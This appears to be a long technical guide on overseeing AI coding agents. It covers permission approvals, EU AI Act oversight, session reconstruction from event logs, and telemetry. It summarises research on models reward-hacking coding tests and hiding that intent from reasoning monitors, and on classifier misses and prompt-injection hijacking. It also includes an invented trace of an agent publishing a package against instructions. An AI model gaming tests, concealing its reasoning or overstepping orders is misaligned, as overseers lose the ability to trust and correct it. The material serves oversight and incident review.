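An approval protects the customer only if the person giving it reads the request. Most of the evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which sells an automatic alternative to human approval, and concerns Claude Code, which developers often use while at their keyboards.

Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts according to the engineering essay, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

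An experiment in the August article tested people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers rejected the command less often as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

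These testers were not risking projects of their own, so they might have read less carefully than an engineer protecting her company's database. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. The decline over a session is more useful to a customer planning approvals, because it suggests that each additional prompt makes later ones less effective.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

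The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. Anthropic accepted part of that miss rate to reduce false alarms. A fast first stage missed only 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. A second, more careful stage cut those false alarms to 0.4 percent but let more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a shared branch's history.

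Outside testers found the later version stronger against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode.

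Anthropic doesn't state whether the `auto` policy in Managed Agents uses the same classifier as Claude Code, so a customer shouldn't assume the same error rates. Claude Code also hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. For Managed Agents, Anthropic states only that the session keeps running after a refusal. A customer can count refusals in its own software and interrupt the session when there are too many.

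Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, examined how Claude Code users change with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, interrupts also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that some of the shift may simply reflect users changing a default they disliked. Still, experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Nobody is watching during an unattended run, so a customer who turns off approvals loses both protections.

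### Frequent approval or fewer stops

A careful reviewer has information that a classifier lacks, such as what she meant by "clean up the PR". Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Frequent approval also makes a particular person answerable for each action, if the record identifies who approved it.

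Few people stay careful, and many respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This may mean that people pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

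Fewer approval stops are more practical for an overnight run. If the firm required approval for every shell command, the build agent would stop at its first test run and wait until morning. It makes more sense to let the agent work freely on a disposable copy of the code and to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as merging a change, publishing a package or deleting production data. If an action should never happen, the firm should disable the tool, close the network or issue a token without the necessary permission, so that nobody can approve the action by mistake.

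On Anthropic's platform, an approval policy applies to a whole tool and can't single out one shell command. To require approval only for merging, the firm can connect the agent to its git host through MCP and set `always_ask` on the merge tool alone. The shell's git token must also be unable to merge, or the agent could avoid the approval by merging from the command line. In the morning, the engineer only has to decide whether to approve the merge, and she can read the full change and run the tests on another machine first.

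### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, except some that pose no significant risk. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices and machinery, that need an outside safety assessment under EU law. Once the high-risk rules take effect, Article 14 would cover an agent that ranks job applicants overnight, but normally not one that repairs software builds.

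The company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name must design it for oversight. The Act calls this company the provider, but for a recruitment agent built on a hosted platform, the provider could be the customer rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting where people use it.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but it does require two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

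The Article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. An approval button would be weak evidence of effective oversight if reviewers accepted almost every request, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. An interrupt would not necessarily meet the requirement for a safe halt either, since it can leave a workflow running. A company that runs a high-risk agent should rehearse the whole procedure of interrupting the agent, ending its background runs and revoking its credentials, and measure how long the agent's effects on outside systems take to stop.

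## Reconstructing a session from its event history

Suppose an engineer at the software firm finds that the build agent published a package overnight when nobody wanted it to. She has to work out how that happened from the session's event history. The agent's own messages aren't enough, because they can be wrong and other agents in the session may have done part of the work.

She can start by finding out which configuration the agent ran with. Then she fetches every event, puts them in order, matches tool calls to their results, separates the agents' threads, and marks approvals and interruptions. Finally, she writes a timeline that distinguishes what the events show from what she infers.

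### What each kind of event can answer

Anthropic gives each stored event a type that consists of a family and an action, such as `agent.tool_use`.

| Family | What it covers | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | Messages, interrupts, approvals, denials and custom tool results | What did the customer's side send? |
| `system` | Instructions added during the session | Did the agent's standing instructions change partway through? |
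| `agent` | Messages, tool calls, tool results and compaction | What did the agent write and request, and what came back? |
| `session` | Running, idle, errors, configuration changes and cost | When did the session work, wait or fail? |
| `session.thread_*` | The creation and status of each agent's thread | Which agents took part, and when? |
| `span` | The start and end of model requests and outcome evaluations | When did the harness call the model, and how much text did it send? |
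| `workflow_run` | The creation, phases, errors and end of background work | What did the agent start in the background, and how did it end? |

A `user` event can come from software, so it isn't evidence that a person did anything. The firm's monitoring program sends the opening message as a `user.message`. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer's worker also sends shell command output as a `user.tool_result`.

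The event that marks the end of a model request includes token counts, which show roughly how full the context window was but not what it contained. If the input falls from 140,000 tokens to 12,000 just after a compaction event, the model no longer had most of the earlier conversation in its context. The compaction event contains only an identifier and a time, so a reviewer can't read the summary there.

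Outcome evaluations appear if the customer gave the agent a written standard to meet. A grader then checks the work and can send it back for revision. A verdict of `satisfied` is only the grader's automated judgement.

### Establish the configuration

The firm may have changed the agent since the night in question, so its current settings may differ from those the session used. The session records the agent's version number, but a customer can override parts of the configuration when creating a session and change other parts later. Each later change takes effect on the next turn and produces a `session.updated` event containing only the changed fields. A `system.message` event can add instructions without changing the original system prompt. To reconstruct the configuration, the reviewer starts with the recorded version, adds any overrides, and then applies the later changes in order.

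A list of the session's threads makes reconstruction easier. According to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Threads*, each thread has a snapshot of the agent's model, system prompt, tools, permission policies and version when the thread began.

When an agent delegates work, it can define a helper called an inline agent, which the platform doesn't save as a reusable agent. The later edition of Anthropic's *Threads* confirms that an inline agent has no identifier or version. The thread's entry may be the only record of the helper's configuration, so the reviewer should save that entry.

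She should also use documentation from the time of the session. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* stated that agents in a session did not share tools. The current guide, Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, states that an inline agent uses the tools of the agent that the session runs. Inline agents and background workflows are also on by default in the newer multi-agent setting, so a customer who moved an old agent to that setting without switching them off may find unplanned threads.

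### Fetch every event and put the events in order

The platform returns the history in pages. Anthropic's *List Events* shows a response with a `next_page` value, which the reviewer sends back to get the following page. One of Anthropic's sample scripts for listing past events reads only a single page, `events.data`. A reviewer who copied it for a long session could miss the end of the session without seeing an error. She should keep requesting pages until none remain, and save the raw responses before filtering or reformatting them.

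The platform returns events in order of `processed_at`, the time it finished processing each one, with the oldest first by default. A message or interrupt from the customer can wait in a queue first, so the history shows when an interrupt took effect but not when the engineer sent it. She would have to get the sending time from her own application's log. The time-range filters also use the processing time, although their names begin with `created_at`. A search that ends at the moment of an incident could therefore miss a message that someone sent before the incident but the platform processed afterwards.

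Two events can have the same timestamp. In Anthropic's sample response, a customer's question and the agent's reply are both timestamped 10:00:00. The reviewer should keep such events in the order the server returned them, but shouldn't infer cause and effect from that order alone.

Some of the customer's messages may never have reached the agent. When repeated errors use up the platform's retries, the platform discards any queued input and the session goes idle. If the firm's log shows an instruction that doesn't appear in the history, it may have been discarded this way.

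### Match calls to results

Several tool calls can be open at once, so the first result listed after a call may belong to a different call. Each result includes its call's identifier in a separate field, and the reviewer should use that identifier to match results to calls.

A tool call without a result needs an explanation. The reviewer may have missed a page of the event history, or the session may have failed before the tool returned. A refused call still has a result, because the agent receives an error. Custom tools can also produce two results for one call. The server accepts the second but ignores it, so the agent acted on the first.

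The event for each call to a built-in or MCP tool also records the outcome of its permission check as `allow`, `ask` or `deny`. Most of these events name the policy behind the outcome. Under the `auto` policy, Anthropic adds a reason code when the server refuses a call or can't decide. A refusal that names no policy shows that the agent tried to call a tool the session didn't have. Events for custom tools, which the policies don't cover, contain none of this information.

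### Separate the threads

When several agents work in one session, each has its own thread with its own conversation history. The session-level history is the main agent's thread, which Anthropic calls the primary thread. It includes the creation of other threads, messages between the main agent and other agents, and any subagent tool call that is waiting for approval. A subagent's other tool calls are apparently only in its own thread. The reviewer therefore has to list all the threads and fetch the events of each. The session viewer gives every thread its own lane on the timeline, but it lists raw events for only one thread at a time.

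Merging the threads creates duplicates because the platform copies some events from a subagent's thread to the primary thread and records a message between agents twice, once for the sender and once for the recipient. A reviewer who overlooks this could count one deletion that waited for approval as two.

The agents have separate conversations but share a sandbox, its files and the vault credentials. If a test file changed overnight, a reviewer can't rule out a subagent by reading only the main agent's thread, and has to search every thread for commands that could have touched the file. Likewise, a git host's log may show only that somebody used the shared credential, in which case the tool calls are the best way to tell which agent pushed the change.

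An agent can also consult an advisor, a second model that reads the main conversation and offers guidance. The consultation appears as a short-lived thread with no tool calls. With some advisor models, including the newest Opus model in Anthropic's example, the agent reads the full advice but the customer sees only a placeholder. If the agent changes course just afterwards, the reviewer can note the timing but can't read the advice. The advice can arrive after the event that marks the end of the advisor's thread, so this order doesn't indicate a fault.

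In a background workflow, the agent that writes the program also names its phases, so a phase called "Verify all tests" shows what the agent intended to do. The event that marks the end of a phase does not show whether the program finished that phase's work. A result of `completed` means the program ran to its end, but Anthropic warns that this "does not say whether the work succeeded". To find that out, the reviewer has to open the workflow's threads and read the tool results.

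### What an approval event proves

When a person or program answers a request for approval, the platform records a `user.tool_confirmation` event. Anthropic's reference lists seven fields for this event: its type and identifier, the identifier of the tool call, the answer, an optional message, the processing time, and the subagent's thread if there is one. None of them identifies the person who approved the call.

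The confirmation event shows that someone or something with access to the session allowed this call. The platform rejects a confirmation for a call that wasn't waiting for one, so the approval can't be for a command that policy had already allowed. The event doesn't show whether the approver read the command or what the approval screen displayed.

The customer's application has to keep its own record of who was signed in, what text that person saw, when they answered, and which tool call the answer was for. The customer can't write a name into the approval itself, because the platform accepts the optional message only with a denial. Anthropic also lets people approve calls from a terminal, which would presumably bypass the application's record, so the customer should either prohibit terminal approvals or log them separately.

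Interrupt events don't identify the sender either, and an interrupt can leave some of the agent's output out of the history. According to Anthropic's *Stream Events*, the platform produces no final message for a model request that an interrupt cuts off. The history shows the request's start and end with nothing from the agent between them, even if someone watching live saw half a sentence appear. The session then goes idle with the reason `end_turn`, the same value as after a finished turn, although Anthropic's interface reference defines it as the agent completing its turn naturally.

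### A worked example

The following trace is invented. The firm has connected its build agent to the git host through MCP and requires approval before the agent starts a pipeline, which is a series of steps that the git host runs on its own machines. "Reader" is a subagent. The trace omits routine status events.

| No. | Time | Thread | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23:00:04 | Main | `user.message` | "Make the tests on build-fix pass. Don't change the tests or publish anything." |
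| 2 | 02:02:40 | Main | `agent.thread_context_compacted` | None |
| 3 | 02:03:15 | Main | `session.thread_created` | A thread for the agent "Reader" |
| 4 | 02:03:16 | Main | `agent.thread_message_sent` | "Check what the verify pipeline does." |
| 5 | 02:03:29 | Reader | `agent.tool_use` | `head -n 40 pipelines/verify.yml`; permission `allow` |
| 6 | 02:03:30 | Reader | `agent.tool_result` for 5 | Forty lines, all of them test steps |
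| 7 | 02:03:52 | Main | `agent.thread_message_received` | "The verify pipeline only runs the tests." |
| 8 | 02:04:10 | Main | `agent.mcp_tool_use` | `run_pipeline`, name "verify"; permission `ask` |
| 9 | 02:04:11 | Main | `session.status_idle` | `requires_action`, waiting on 8 |
| 10 | 02:04:13 | Main | `user.tool_confirmation` for 8 | `allow` |
| 11 | 02:19:47 | Main | `agent.mcp_tool_result` for 8 | "Tests passed. Published date-utils 2.3.2." |
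| 12 | 02:19:48 | Main | `span.model_request_start` | None |
| 13 | 02:21:30 | Main | `span.model_request_end` | Token counts |
| 14 | 02:21:30 | Main | `user.interrupt` | None |
| 15 | 02:21:31 | Main | `session.status_idle` | `end_turn` |

If the history is complete and unaltered, these events prove the following. The subagent asked for only the first 40 lines of the pipeline file, then reported that the pipeline only ran tests. The main agent received that report and asked to start the pipeline. The platform held the call for approval, and an approval arrived. The tool then returned text reporting that it had published a package. Somebody or something later interrupted the agent, so the closing `end_turn` doesn't mean the agent had finished.

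Other conclusions are likely but need evidence from elsewhere. The package probably reached the registry, which the engineer can confirm from the registry's upload log. The instruction to publish is probably below line 40 of the pipeline file, and the engineer can check this in the version that the subagent read. The approval came three seconds after the call, which suggests that a script sent it, although an engineer who was watching could have answered that fast. The false report probably influenced the main agent. Compaction may also have removed the order not to publish, since event 2 comes after the order and before the pipeline call.

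The events don't show who approved the call, whether the main agent still had the order in its context window, or whether another team's build downloaded the new package. The engineer also can't tell what the model was producing during the 102 seconds before the interrupt. It might have been about to report the mistake or start another pipeline.

The subagent's thread shows that, before starting the pipeline, the main agent asked for a check of what it did, and that the check was inadequate. With only the main thread, the engineer might conclude that the main agent hadn't checked the pipeline at all. A better approval screen might not have helped, because even a careful approver would have seen a request to run something called "verify". The firm could prevent a repeat by moving the publishing step out of that pipeline or by giving the pipeline no permission to publish.

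In the timeline, the entry for 02:19:47 could read: "Observed: the pipeline tool returned text reporting that it had published date-utils 2.3.2 (event 11). Inferred: the package reached the registry. To check: the registry's upload log." Adding an event's identifier to the session's address opens the session viewer at that event, so the engineer can link each entry to its source. A colleague can then challenge an inference without reconstructing the whole night's events.

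### When nobody was connected to an OpenAI session

On Anthropic's platform, a reviewer who wasn't watching a session live misses only the streamed fragments of text. This gap matters mainly when an interrupt or error stopped a message halfway.

A reviewer of an OpenAI session may have only the saved items (messages and tool calls), without some of the intermediate events. OpenAI doesn't list which events are lost. If the invented session had run on OpenAI's platform, the engineer would probably find the pipeline call and its result among the saved items, but she couldn't treat the absence of some other event as proof that it never happened.

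Saved items don't show which approval requests still need an answer. The session object lists the actions it is currently waiting for, but a reviewer usually wants to know what was waiting at an earlier time, such as 2 a.m. OpenAI can automatically message a customer's software when a session needs an action. The message gives the kind of action but not the call's identifier or arguments, so the software has to retrieve the session when the message arrives and save those details.

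A customer who wants the live events therefore needs a recorder, a program that connects before the first message and saves everything it receives. OpenAI's sample code is risky to build on because it stops reading when the main agent's turn completes, so it would miss any later turn. The recorder should stay connected, log the times of any lost connection, and fetch the saved items when it reconnects. The saved items come in pages too, and one page may not contain all the items from a turn.

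One advantage of OpenAI's live events is that they use different types for completed, failed and cancelled turns. Someone who recorded the stream could tell a cancelled turn from a completed one without searching for an earlier interrupt. Before relying on these events, customers should run a test session and check how many of them they can still retrieve the next day. A completed turn can still include a failed tool call.

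### Why a rerun doesn't reproduce the session

If the engineer starts a new session with the same agent version and opening message, the result could be quite different. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a small difference early in the night can lead to different commands and a different summary at compaction.

The harness may also have changed. Anthropic says that in Managed Agents the harness "evolves alongside the model". For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic had its harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary. The documented agent configuration doesn't appear to fix the version of the hosted harness, so the same agent version could behave differently a month later.

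Permission checks under the `auto` policy can also vary, since they depend partly on the agent's earlier calls. The registry now contains date-utils 2.3.2, so the tests might pass at once and the agent would have no reason to start the pipeline. A rerun with working credentials could publish another package.

Repeating a recorded command is more informative than repeating the session. The engineer can copy that night's version of the code to an isolated machine without credentials and run `head -n 40 pipelines/verify.yml`. If the output matches event 6 and the publishing step is on line 52, she has explained the subagent's mistake without running a model.

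Rerunning the agent is still useful for testing a correction. The engineer can replace the pipeline tool with a harmless imitation and run the task twenty times with the old instructions and twenty with the new ones. If the agent starts the pipeline in twelve of the old runs and none of the new ones, that is good evidence that the new instructions help under test conditions, but it doesn't establish why the agent started the pipeline on the original night.

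## Filling the gaps in the event history

An event history records what passed between the model and its tools. In the invented trace, it showed the engineer that a pipeline had reported publishing date-utils 2.3.2, but she had to check the registry to see whether the package was there. The history also omits some of what she needed, such as the model's reasoning before a call and the programs that a script starts. Other records can supply some of this information, but the customer has to turn most of them on before the session begins.

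### Where the model's reasoning goes

Many current models write out their reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer or call a tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has "always-on" thinking. An agent that uses this model therefore reasons in every session, whether or not a reviewer can read that reasoning.

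Anthropic describes the record of this reasoning in two ways. In its event reference, it lists only a type, an identifier and a time for the `agent.thinking` event, which it calls "a progress signal, not a content carrier". Its guide to the session viewer lists thinking among the things the transcript shows. Both descriptions could be accurate if the viewer displays text that the events interface doesn't return, or if the transcript only marks where the model was thinking. Neither document specifies whether any text is complete or summarised.

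A customer can check this by running a short session on a hard problem and comparing the transcript with the events from the API. The viewer also lets users download events as JSON, a structured text format, so the customer should check whether the reasoning appears in that file too. If it appears only on the screen, an automated archive won't contain it, and an investigator will have to copy it by hand.

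Any reasoning text in the viewer is probably a summary. Customers who called the Claude 4 models of 2025 through the Messages API paid for the full reasoning but received a summary written by a different model. A gateway on the self-hosted platform wouldn't recover the full reasoning, because it can save only what the model's host returns.

OpenAI's customers should expect no more than this. OpenAI doesn't mention reasoning in its guide to saved items. In 2025, its Responses API, the general interface for model requests, returned a summary of the reasoning if the developer asked for one. It could also return the reasoning itself, but only in encrypted form.

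| Interface | What a customer gets of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, events interface | A marker with a time |
| Anthropic, session viewer | "Thinking", probably summarised; test |
| Anthropic, Messages API with Claude 4 models (2025) | A summary written by another model |
| OpenAI, saved items in the Agents API | None documented; test |
| OpenAI, Responses API (2025) | A summary on request, or an encrypted copy |

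Token counts give a rough indication of how much a model reasoned. If a request produced 9,000 output tokens but the resulting message and tool call account for only 200, most of the remainder was presumably reasoning. In the invented trace, the model worked for 102 seconds before somebody interrupted it. A high token count at the end of that request would suggest that the model had been reasoning at length, but would not show what it was reasoning about.

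### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Even the full text may leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

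The same researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the problem. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

These results may make reasoning look less useful for reviewing an agent than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models had to work through a hint in writing to use it, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. A long attack or an elaborate plan is therefore more likely to leave traces in the reasoning than a small bias.

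An OpenAI experiment is closer to the build-repair job. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. A second model that could read the first model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60 percent. But when OpenAI penalised the cheating model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

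The value of reasoning as evidence therefore depends on how the provider trained the model, and it can change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so results from 2025 models may not apply to it. The researchers in these experiments also read the models' full reasoning. A reviewer who sees only a summary has less evidence, because the summarising model could omit the one sentence that matters.

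Reasoning is most useful to an investigation as a lead. If the build agent's reasoning includes "deleting this test is the quickest way to a green build", the engineer knows which edit to look for and has good evidence that the deletion was deliberate. If the agent wrote only that the test was obsolete, she still has to check whether it was. If the reasoning doesn't mention the test, the agent may still have deleted it to get the build to pass.

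Anthropic also suggests telling the agent, in its system prompt, to summarise what it did and found. This takes very little work and produces a readable log that helps an engineer navigate a long session. But the summary is the agent's own account, so it can contain the same mistakes that the reviewer is trying to find.

### What compaction left out

The compaction event doesn't include the summary, so the engineer couldn't find out whether the agent still had the order not to publish.

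On the self-hosted platform, she could answer her question with a gateway that saves every model request, because the first request after compaction has to contain the summary. In the other arrangements, she might be able to use an exported trace. Customers can choose to include prompts and responses in Anthropic's traces, but they should run a test session to confirm that the text of a Managed Agents request arrives in full. Anthropic lists compaction among the steps that a trace covers for its agents in Excel, Word and other Office programs. The same test would show whether a Managed Agents trace has this step and whether it contains the summary.

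An engineer could also ask the agent what it had been told about publishing. A wrong answer would suggest that the instruction was no longer in its context window. A correct answer wouldn't prove that it was still there, because the agent might have found the answer in a file or guessed it. Asking adds events to the session and could restart work, so she should first save the history and remove the agent's ability to publish.

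A customer can reduce the need for this reconstruction. Its application can watch for the compaction event and resend the most important restrictions, which also leaves a dated entry in the history. The reminder may wait in the queue while the agent keeps working, so it doesn't replace limits on the access token or the network. A model with a larger context window, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which accepts a million tokens, may also help, but it delays compaction only if the Managed Agents harness raises its threshold to match.

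### Content withheld under the provider's policy

The empty placeholder for withheld content shows a reviewer only where text is missing. A turn can also end in a refusal, for example when a safety classifier blocks the model's response. The session's stop reason is then `refusal`, and Anthropic may add a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, an explanation, or both. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation can change, so customers' software shouldn't interpret it.

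A build agent could plausibly run into such a refusal while repairing a security library, so the `cyber` category doesn't prove that the agent attempted an attack. The category records which policy the classifier applied, and classifiers make mistakes.

Sometimes the customer already has the withheld text. If it came from a custom tool, the customer's application produced it. If it is command output from a self-hosted sandbox, the worker had it before posting it to Anthropic. The reviewer can also compare the worker's results with the provider's history if the worker saves a copy of each one before sending it. Text that the model generated is much harder to recover, and the customer would have to ask the provider for it.

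### What an OpenTelemetry trace adds

A single shell command can start dozens of programs that the event history doesn't list. Many customers will first look to OpenTelemetry for the missing detail. It is an open format for recording linked, timed operations, and many companies' monitoring products can read it.

Anthropic began exporting such traces from Managed Agents on 14 October 2026, in public beta. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) explains that each agent turn, model call and tool use appears in the customer's monitoring product with its duration, token counts and identifiers. Each timed operation in a trace is called a span. AAIF's *Agent observability* describes the standard arrangement as an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool calls. These names were still experimental in mid-2026,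 and a customer's dashboards and alerts could stop working if the names change.

An Admin has to add a destination in Anthropic's Console before any traces from Managed Agents arrive. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) reports that the default setting sends only metadata, such as times and token counts, and not the text of prompts and responses. Sending the text requires a separate setting, "Full content". Digital Matters advises web agencies to leave this setting off until a client has agreed in writing, because the text goes to another company.

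Digital Matters also distinguishes this Console export from tracing in Anthropic's software libraries, which runs in the customer's own code. Library tracing misses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, while the Console export misses tools that the library runs on the customer's side. A customer can use both, and the spans for a request then appear in a single trace. Library tracing could help with approvals, since the customer's application can record in its own span which engineer was signed in.

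A trace makes it easier to see which step was slow or failed, and to match that step with logs from the customer's other systems. It also leaves a copy of the session's outline outside the provider's platform. But Anthropic's servers generate both the trace and the event history, so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm that either is accurate.

A trace also shows little of what happened inside a command. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for customers who run the agent loop themselves, a command's own spans are nested under the tool call only if the command produces them, and most shell scripts don't. Anthropic says that programs Claude Code starts through the shell don't inherit its export settings, so even a program that can produce spans might have nowhere to send them. Managed Agents probably has the same limitation, which a customer can test by running a script that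 starts a few other programs.

Traces can also lose data without warning. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the program that exports telemetry runs inside the agent's virtual machine. Anthropic warns that the platform silently drops the traffic if the network rules don't allow the receiving server. When an administrator changes the settings, sessions that are already open don't pick up the change. Third-party tools can also have gaps. The wrapper described in LangChain's *Trace with Claude Managed Agents* records only top-level session events and doesn't yet fully trace subagents, so in the invented trace it would not have recorded that the subagent read only forty lines of the pipeline file.

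As a simple check, reviewers can count the tool calls across all threads in the event history and compare the total with the number of tool spans in the trace. If the two differ, reviewers shouldn't treat the trace as complete, though the difference alone doesn't show what is missing.

### Watching the machine and the network

The operating system can better record what a command did, because programs have to go through it to start other programs, open files or make network connections. On Linux, the built-in audit system can log each new program with its arguments, its user and the program that started it. By following which program started which, a reviewer can trace a chain from the agent's shell command to a script and from the script to a download.

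This logging can slow a busy machine and miss events. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) found that existing collectors, including the standard Linux one, slowed demanding workloads to between half and an eighth of normal speed and lost most events under sustained load. A large software build starts thousands of short-lived programs, so the customer should test the logger during a real build. Linux counts lost audit events, and the reviewer should save that count with the log.

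*eAudit* and newer tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system whenever a chosen event occurs. Zheng, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one such tool, *AgentSight*, for AI agents. It captures the agent's encrypted exchanges with the model at the point where they are readable, records system activity at the same time, and links the two. A reviewer can then see which model response led to which programs running. The researchers report a slowdown of less than 3 percent and demonstrate the tool on cases that include a prompt injection. These demonstrations don't establish what share of harmful actions it would catch in ordinary use.

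*AgentSight* also works best when the harness and the agent's commands run on the same machine. With a self-hosted sandbox, the harness runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, so a monitor on the customer's machine can't capture the model's requests and responses. It can still record the commands and their effects, which the reviewer can match to the event history by time and command text. Running each session in its own container makes the matching much easier, because every program in the container belongs to that session.

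Customers can't install this kind of monitoring for a provider-hosted sandbox because they have no access to the underlying machine. A logger inside the sandbox would help with honest mistakes, but Pluto Security found that the agent had full administrator rights there, so a hijacked agent could switch the logger off. Customers who need a trustworthy process log therefore have to host the sandbox themselves. If they isolate it with gVisor, as Anthropic does, they should use gVisor's own monitoring, because ordinary logging on the host mostly records gVisor's activity instead of the agent's.

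Network logs are cheaper to keep. A firewall or proxy can record every destination, the time, and how much data went each way. Encryption usually hides the contents, and a log from a separate firewall doesn't identify the program that made the connection. In a hosted sandbox, this information is available at the provider's proxy, so customers who would need it after an incident should ask in advance whether the provider keeps it and will share it.

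Comparing two file snapshots shows what changed on disk between them. Each snapshot can be a list of every file with its hash, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents change. These lists take little space and are enough to find additions, edits and deletions. They can't show which files the agent read, or files created and deleted between snapshots. For hosted sessions, Anthropic's viewer lists files that the agent wrote to one output folder, so the agent should save a copy of its full code changes there or push them to a working branch.

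### Changes in outside services

The event history contains the agent's request to an outside service and the service's reply. The service's audit log is better evidence of what changed, and it can show actions that never passed through the session, such as a push made with a stolen token.

These logs usually identify an account but not an agent. The firm can give each agent its own account, or at least put the session's identifier in every commit message. An attacker can fake a commit message, so separate accounts are stronger evidence of which agent acted.

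An administrator should also check what the service logs by default. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, automatically records administrative actions in a cloud account, but it logs reads and writes of individual stored files only if the customer turns this on. If an agent copies files from a storage bucket while this logging is off, the firm might not know which files the agent took.

### Memory from earlier sessions

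An agent with a memory store can act on something it wrote weeks earlier. If the build agent noted in October that "the payment tests are unreliable, skip them", it might skip them in November during a session whose messages never mention the payment tests. The reviewer would then have to find the October session to trace the mistake to its origin.

The Resources tab in Anthropic's session viewer lists the memories in each attached store and the changes that the session made to them. A reviewer can work backwards through earlier sessions to find the one that added a particular note, and then read what prompted it. The cause might be a genuine test failure or an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page.

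Dreaming makes the search harder because it writes new memories between sessions, so a note may not appear among any working session's changes. The note could also combine material from several sessions, one of which contained the planted text. A customer who uses dreaming on agents with important permissions should save a copy of the memory store before and after each dreaming run.

Saving another copy when a session starts also records what the agent had available, even if somebody edits the store later. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer should also save the local copy when the session ends, since a shell command can change it without changing Anthropic's copy.

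The table below lists who can provide each record. If nobody collected one of these records at the time, it cannot be reliably reconstructed later.

| Record | What it adds | What it usually misses | Who has to arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | Timing, errors and identifiers; text if the customer enables it | Programs inside a command | An Admin in Anthropic's Console |
| Process log | Programs, their arguments and what started them | The contents of encrypted traffic | Whoever runs the sandbox's machine |
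| Network log | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Contents, and often the program responsible | Whoever runs the firewall or proxy |
| File snapshots | Files that appeared, changed or disappeared | Files that were only read or existed briefly | Whoever runs the sandbox, or the agent through git |
| Outside service's audit log | What an account did there | Which agent did it, and why | The service's administrator |
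| Memory copies | Notes available to the agent at the time | Whether the agent relied on them | The customer |

### One command and three hosts

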